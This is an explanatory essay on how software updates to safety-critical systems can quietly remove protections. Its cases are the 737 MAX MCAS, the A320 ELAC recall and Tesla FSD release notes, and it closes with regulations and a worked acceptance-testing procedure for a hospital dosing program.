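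Boeing argued that MCAS could be left out of the manuals because pilots already had a procedure for a tail that moves by itself, whatever the cause. That procedure worked if the crew got as far as switching off the motor, but it relied on a quick diagnosis. According to Business Jet Traveler, federal guidelines assume that a pilot will respond to this condition within four seconds. The final version of MCAS could move the tail by 2.5 degrees in one activation, at about 0.27 degrees per second. A pilot who responded after four seconds would stop it at about 1.1 degrees, but one who took as long as the test pilot would respond only after it had moved the full 2.5 degrees.

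Boeing also had a financial reason to treat MCAS as a minor change. According to the House inquiry, as quoted by AirInsight, Boeing's contract with Southwest Airlines required it to cut the price of each aircraft by at least $1 million if the FAA required simulator training for pilots moving from the older 737. This motive does not prove why any particular employee left MCAS out of a document.

Dividing the approval work into pieces made the problem harder to see. The Daily World's *FAA calls for changes to how new planes are certified* reports that a panel of aviation authorities found that the documents Boeing submitted did not evaluate MCAS "as a complete and integrated function". One reviewer could learn from one document what MCAS did, and another could learn from a different document how often a sensor fails, without either asking what the pilots would face if a sensor failure affected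 MCAS.

### The alert that worked on one aircraft in five

The alert for disagreeing sensors was supposed to be standard on every 737 MAX. It did not work on about 80% of the fleet.

Boeing said in a public statement in May 2019 that the display software had linked the alert to a separate angle-of-attack indicator, which airlines could buy as an option. The alert worked only on aircraft with the indicator. When engineers noticed this in 2017, a company review concluded that the missing alert did not affect safety, because pilots had other displays for the information they needed to fly. Boeing planned to separate the two features in a 2020 software update. It said that its senior leaders did not learn of the problem until after the Lion Air crash.

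The alert might not have saved Lion Air 610. The crew already had several alerts about disagreeing instruments, and another would not have revealed MCAS to pilots who had never heard of it. But Boeing considered only the pilots in flight. Indonesia's accident investigators concluded in 2019 that the missing alert also deprived mechanics of a clue. The same aircraft had shown similar problems on its previous flight, which landed safely. With the alert, that crew could have reported a sensor disagreement, giving the mechanics reason to check the sensor before the aircraft flew again.

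The fault also shows why testers need to cover every configuration that customers use. A test of the alert would have passed on an aircraft with the optional indicator.

Disclosure after the first crash did not prevent the second. The FAA required airlines to add emergency procedures to the flight manual, and the Ethiopian crew supposedly knew about MCAS and how to disable it, according to Barshi and colleagues. But because of the design, the crew still faced a confusing emergency with little time to solve it.

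The eventual repair changed the design. FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020) required new software for the flight control computers and displays, as well as revised procedures. Claims Journal's *Boeing, FAA Failures To Blame For 737 Max Crashes* (2020) reports that the FAA also required MCAS to take data from two sensors. This work produced a new fault. The system was meant to check at power-up that its monitors were working, so that no fault could stay hidden, but one monitor did not start correctly during a technical review, according to AirlineRatings' *Bouquets and brickbats for Boeing special committee report*. Boeing found the problem before it finished the software.

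### The Airbus A320: a vulnerability in one software version

On 30 October 2025, JetBlue flight 1230 from Cancun to Newark was cruising at 35,000 feet in smooth air when its nose dropped without a command. The aircraft lost about 100 feet, and 18 passengers and four flight attendants suffered minor injuries. The crew diverted to Tampa. The NTSB's preliminary findings appear in *Airbus A320-232, N605JB, incident occurred on October 30, 2025* (2026).

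BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025* reports that the nose-down movement lasted four or five seconds before the autopilot corrected it. The movement probably happened as control switched from one elevator and aileron computer (ELAC) to another. These computers move the surfaces that control an A320's pitch and roll.

On 28 November, 29 days after the flight, Airbus alerted operators to a vulnerability. According to Airbus' *Removal of ELAC B L104* (2025), a solar flare could affect one type of ELAC hardware when it ran software version L104. In the worst case, the elevators might move by themselves and overload the aircraft's structure. Earlier software versions for that hardware did not have the vulnerability. Airbus did not explain the difference, but presumably the older software had some feature that kept corrupted data from causing harm,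 and L104 lacked or weakened it.

L104 was meant to improve safety. Airbus's list of modifications describes it as supporting a package called "Safety Beyond Standard". Pilots flying with L104 in ordinary conditions would have had no sign of the vulnerability.

Ordinary test flights probably would not have revealed the fault either. If a fault of this kind causes one incident in five million flights, a programme of 1,000 test flights would have a 1 in 5,000 chance of encountering it. A fleet of 6,000 aircraft that each make five flights a day would encounter it about every five and a half months, so it would probably first appear with passengers on board. Deliberately corrupting the computer's data on the ground is a much faster way to look for the fault.

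### The return to the earlier version

The FAA and EASA, the European aviation regulator, issued emergency directives on the day of Airbus's alert, requiring operators to replace L104 before the next flight, normally with the previous version, L103+. About 6,000 aircraft were affected worldwide, according to ch-aviation's *Airbus recalls around 6,000 A320s* (2025). For about two thirds of them, airlines only had to load the old software, according to industry sources cited in Dawn's *Airbus recalls A320s after flight-control incident* (2025). Some older aircraft needed different hardware.

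A quick return to an earlier version depends on knowing where the new one is installed. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) covered 2,007 US aircraft. About 550 of them might need the change, which would take about three hours per aircraft. American Airlines first identified about 340 of its aircraft but thought the true number would be lower, according to Castanet's *Airlines adopt software fix for Airbus A320*. Version names also caused confusion, and ch-aviation's report on the recall named L104 as the version to install when it was the one to remove.

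Returning to an older software version also removes whatever the update added. Airbus planned to amend its flight documents to match the older software, because pilots need to know which functions they have. In July 2026, EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026) replaced the emergency directive, required flight manual changes and allowed other approved ELAC versions besides L103+.

The cause of the JetBlue incident remains unconfirmed. In January 2026, the NTSB described the software design as a possible contributing factor and said its investigation was continuing. EASA still used the word "possible" in July. Reporter.gr's *Συναγερμός στην παγκόσμια αεροπλοΐα* reports that Thales, which makes the computer, said its hardware met Airbus's specification and the software was not its responsibility. Even if a solar flare did not cause the incident, Airbus found a vulnerability serious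 enough to justify removing the software.

### When customers refuse an update

Customers sometimes decide that an update is worse than the version they have. *Why U.S. airlines balked at adopting Boeing’s latest 737 Max software versions* (Ostrower, 2026) reports that US airlines avoided newer flight management software for the 737 MAX for years because the newer software had faults, and kept a version that was nearly a decade old.

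In one of these faults, the automation may stop guiding the aircraft vertically if the crew changes the planned flight path after an aborted landing. WestJet, a Canadian airline, encountered this in November 2024. Boeing informed all 737 operators 21 months later, in August 2026, according to its statement in CNA's *Boeing flags 737 MAX software glitch affecting landing navigation feature, WSJ reports*. Until then, airlines that had not encountered the fault themselves had no warning of it from Boeing.

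The FAA reviewed the fault on 2 October 2026 and decided it was not a safety risk, because pilots keep full control and the cockpit indications are "clear and unambiguous". This may be right, since pilots watch their flight path closely after an aborted landing. But in the eye-tracking experiments, pilots failed to look at a third or more of the mode changes that the display showed correctly. A simulator trial with ordinary crews would be better evidence than the clarity of the display.

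An operator cannot always refuse an update. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Airlines may refuse delivery as FAA to certify Boeing jet*, the two newest 737 MAX models run only on the newer software. United Airlines said it was not taking new aircraft with that software, so for those models it could avoid the update only by refusing the aircraft. An airline that stays with old software also keeps that software's known faults and misses later fixes. The supplier can make this choice easier by continuing to fix the old version while customers test the new one.

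### Is a release note enough?

Unlike Boeing, which kept MCAS out of the manuals, Tesla published a reduction in one of its protections. In November 2026 it began sending version 15 of Full Self-Driving (FSD) to a first group of owners. Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026) reproduces the release notes. One item, listed as an improvement to driver monitoring, combines two changes. The camera inside the car can now monitor more drivers who wear hats or sunglasses, and the monitoring is less strict in "higher speed driver profiles".

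The first change narrows the monitoring gap described earlier. The second reduces a protection in the profiles where the car drives faster. A driver who looks away for two extra seconds covers another 70 metres at 35 m/s, compared with 50 metres at 25 m/s.

The change may be justified, because a less strict monitor might produce fewer nuisance alerts. But the note omits how much longer a driver may look away and whether Tesla tested the effect on takeover times, so an owner learns that the protection is weaker but cannot judge by how much. The missing information matters because NHTSA is already investigating whether FSD gives drivers enough warning in poor visibility.

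The notes do give a figure for overall performance, a "critical intervention rate" that is 25 times better, but Tesla does not explain how it measured this. If the rate counts how often drivers step in, the effects of the two changes are hard to separate, because a driver who is not watching also steps in less often. A fair comparison would keep the monitoring equally strict in both versions, or count dangerous situations whether or not the driver reacted.

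Another, clearer item describes a new "Bike Rack Mode" that allows FSD to drive with a rack on the back of the car. According to the item, the mode disables the reversing warnings, and FSD will not reverse while it is on. The driver chooses the mode and can read what it turns off, but someone who borrows the car may never have seen the note. If the owner removes the rack and the mode stays on, that driver could reverse by hand and expect a warning that will not come.

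A release note gives the person who installs the update a one-time alert, probably among many other items. That is enough for a change that does not affect how anyone supervises the system. When an update weakens a protection, the note should state what is lost and in which conditions, what the supplier measured, and what the operator should now do differently. The display should also show a lasting notice, and the operator should be able to keep the old setting where that is safe.

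Disclosure also shifts work to the reader, and even with a perfect note, A320 operators would not have known about a vulnerability that Airbus had not yet found.

### What the rules require

US medical device law has the most developed rules for planned changes to AI. Since 2022 a manufacturer has been able to ask the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve a *predetermined change control plan* along with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without a new application. FDA guidance, which it finalised for AI in December 2024, recommends three parts:

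- a description of the planned modifications;
- a protocol for making and testing them, including the data, the retraining method, the measures of performance and the limits for acceptance;
- an assessment of their benefits and risks, including how one change might affect another.

The main advantage is that the manufacturer sets the limits before it sees the results. In the dosing example, a plan would have stopped version 2 if it had a separate limit for blocked overdoses, but not if it had a limit only for accuracy. The plan also covers only changes the manufacturer intends to make, so it does not protect against distribution shift.

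The FDA addressed distribution shift on 30 September 2025, when it asked for public comments on how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use. It asked which measures and data sources to use, what signs should trigger a new evaluation, and how clinicians' use of a device affects its performance. Comments were due by 1 December. The request did not create a duty to monitor every device for drift.

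The European Union's AI Act covers more kinds of system. For those it classes as high-risk, such as some used in hiring or education, the supplier's instructions must describe the system's accuracy, known conditions that can reduce that accuracy, and changes the supplier has already planned. People overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, notice when it malfunctions and stop it. Suppliers must collect evidence of how the system performs after release. Organisations that use the system must monitor it according to the instructions and tell the supplier about risks.

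A supplier must have the system assessed again after making a "substantial modification". This term covers unplanned changes that affect compliance with the Act or alter the system's purpose. The supplier will usually be the first to judge whether its own update qualifies, and it may not know that a small change has affected a protection until it tests that protection.

Most of these duties do not yet apply. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), in the National Law Review, describes an amendment that postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules. The Act leaves cars and aircraft largely to separate legislation.

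UN Regulation No. 156 requires vehicle manufacturers to assess whether an update affects other systems needed for safe driving, and to tell the user what it changes. Countries that approve vehicles under UN rules can enforce this. In the United States, manufacturers instead certify their own vehicles, and the regulator acts mainly when it finds a defect.

The *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), more broadly recommends monitoring a system's behaviour in use and planning for user reports, overrides, incidents and changes. The framework is voluntary and sets no limit on how long a protection may be missing.

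None of these rules explicitly requires a supplier to disable each protection before release and check who finds out, but a customer can make this test a condition of purchase.

### An acceptance procedure

The procedure starts with a list of every protective function, taken from the written envelope and the table of mode changes. The list should include the conditions that can switch a protection off, such as missing data. For each function, the tester first creates the danger it protects against and checks that the protection works. The tester then disables the protection and records whether anything detects the loss, who learns of it, how soon, and what they can do.

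The tester should switch each protection off and also, as in fault injection, feed it old or wrong data.

The hospital with the dosing program can do all this on a separate copy with fictional patients. Suppose that nurses give the first dose 30 minutes after the order. Before testing, the hospital decides that someone who can stop the dose must learn of a loss within 15 minutes, which leaves 15 minutes to act. Version 2 gives these results:

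| Protection | What the tester does | Who learns of the loss, and when | What they can do | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum-dose check | Switches it off | Doctor, at once, because the program refuses all orders | Order through the pharmacist | Pass |
| Maximum-dose check | Enters an overdose of 4 g | Nobody | Nothing | Fail |
| Allergy check | Freezes the list of allergies | Data team, after up to 24 hours | Reload the list, but patients have had the doses | Fail |
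| Kidney adjustment | Withholds kidney test results | Doctor, at once, from a note beside the dose | Look up the result and adjust the dose | Pass, if doctors notice |
| Pharmacist's review | Stops orders from reaching the pharmacist | Pharmacist, within 10 minutes, when a regular test order fails to arrive | Phone the wards to hold doses | Pass |

The fourth result depends on people, so the hospital asks 20 of its doctors to place orders in a simulated ward without telling them what to look for. If only 12 notice the missing kidney results, the note is not a reliable warning, and the program should ask the doctor to confirm the kidney function before it proposes a dose.

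The hospital should run the same tests on version 1. That version passes the second test because it sends every dose in milligrams, so the overdose fault is new. But like the update, it fails the allergy test. The program that doctors are using today therefore has a fault that the hospital needs to fix even if it rejects the update.

Both repairs are simple. The program can send the unit with every dose, and the dose check can reject a dose without one. The allergy check can reject a list that is more than 10 minutes old. But each repair is another change, so the hospital has to repeat all five tests. For instance, the new age limit on the allergy list might block every order during a nightly backup.

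Some failures happen together. If the dose check and the allergy check run on the same machine, one crash disables both. Four protections make six pairs, and the hospital should at least test the pairs that share a server or a data source.

Once version 2 passes, the hospital can install it on a tenth of its wards for a month and keep version 1 ready so it can switch back quickly. This limits the harm from anything the list left out, but it is a weak way to find rare faults. The original overdose fault would let through six overdoses a year across the whole hospital, so a month on a tenth of the wards would produce an average of 0.05. The trial would almost certainly show no overdoses, so the tests with deliberate overdoses have to come first.
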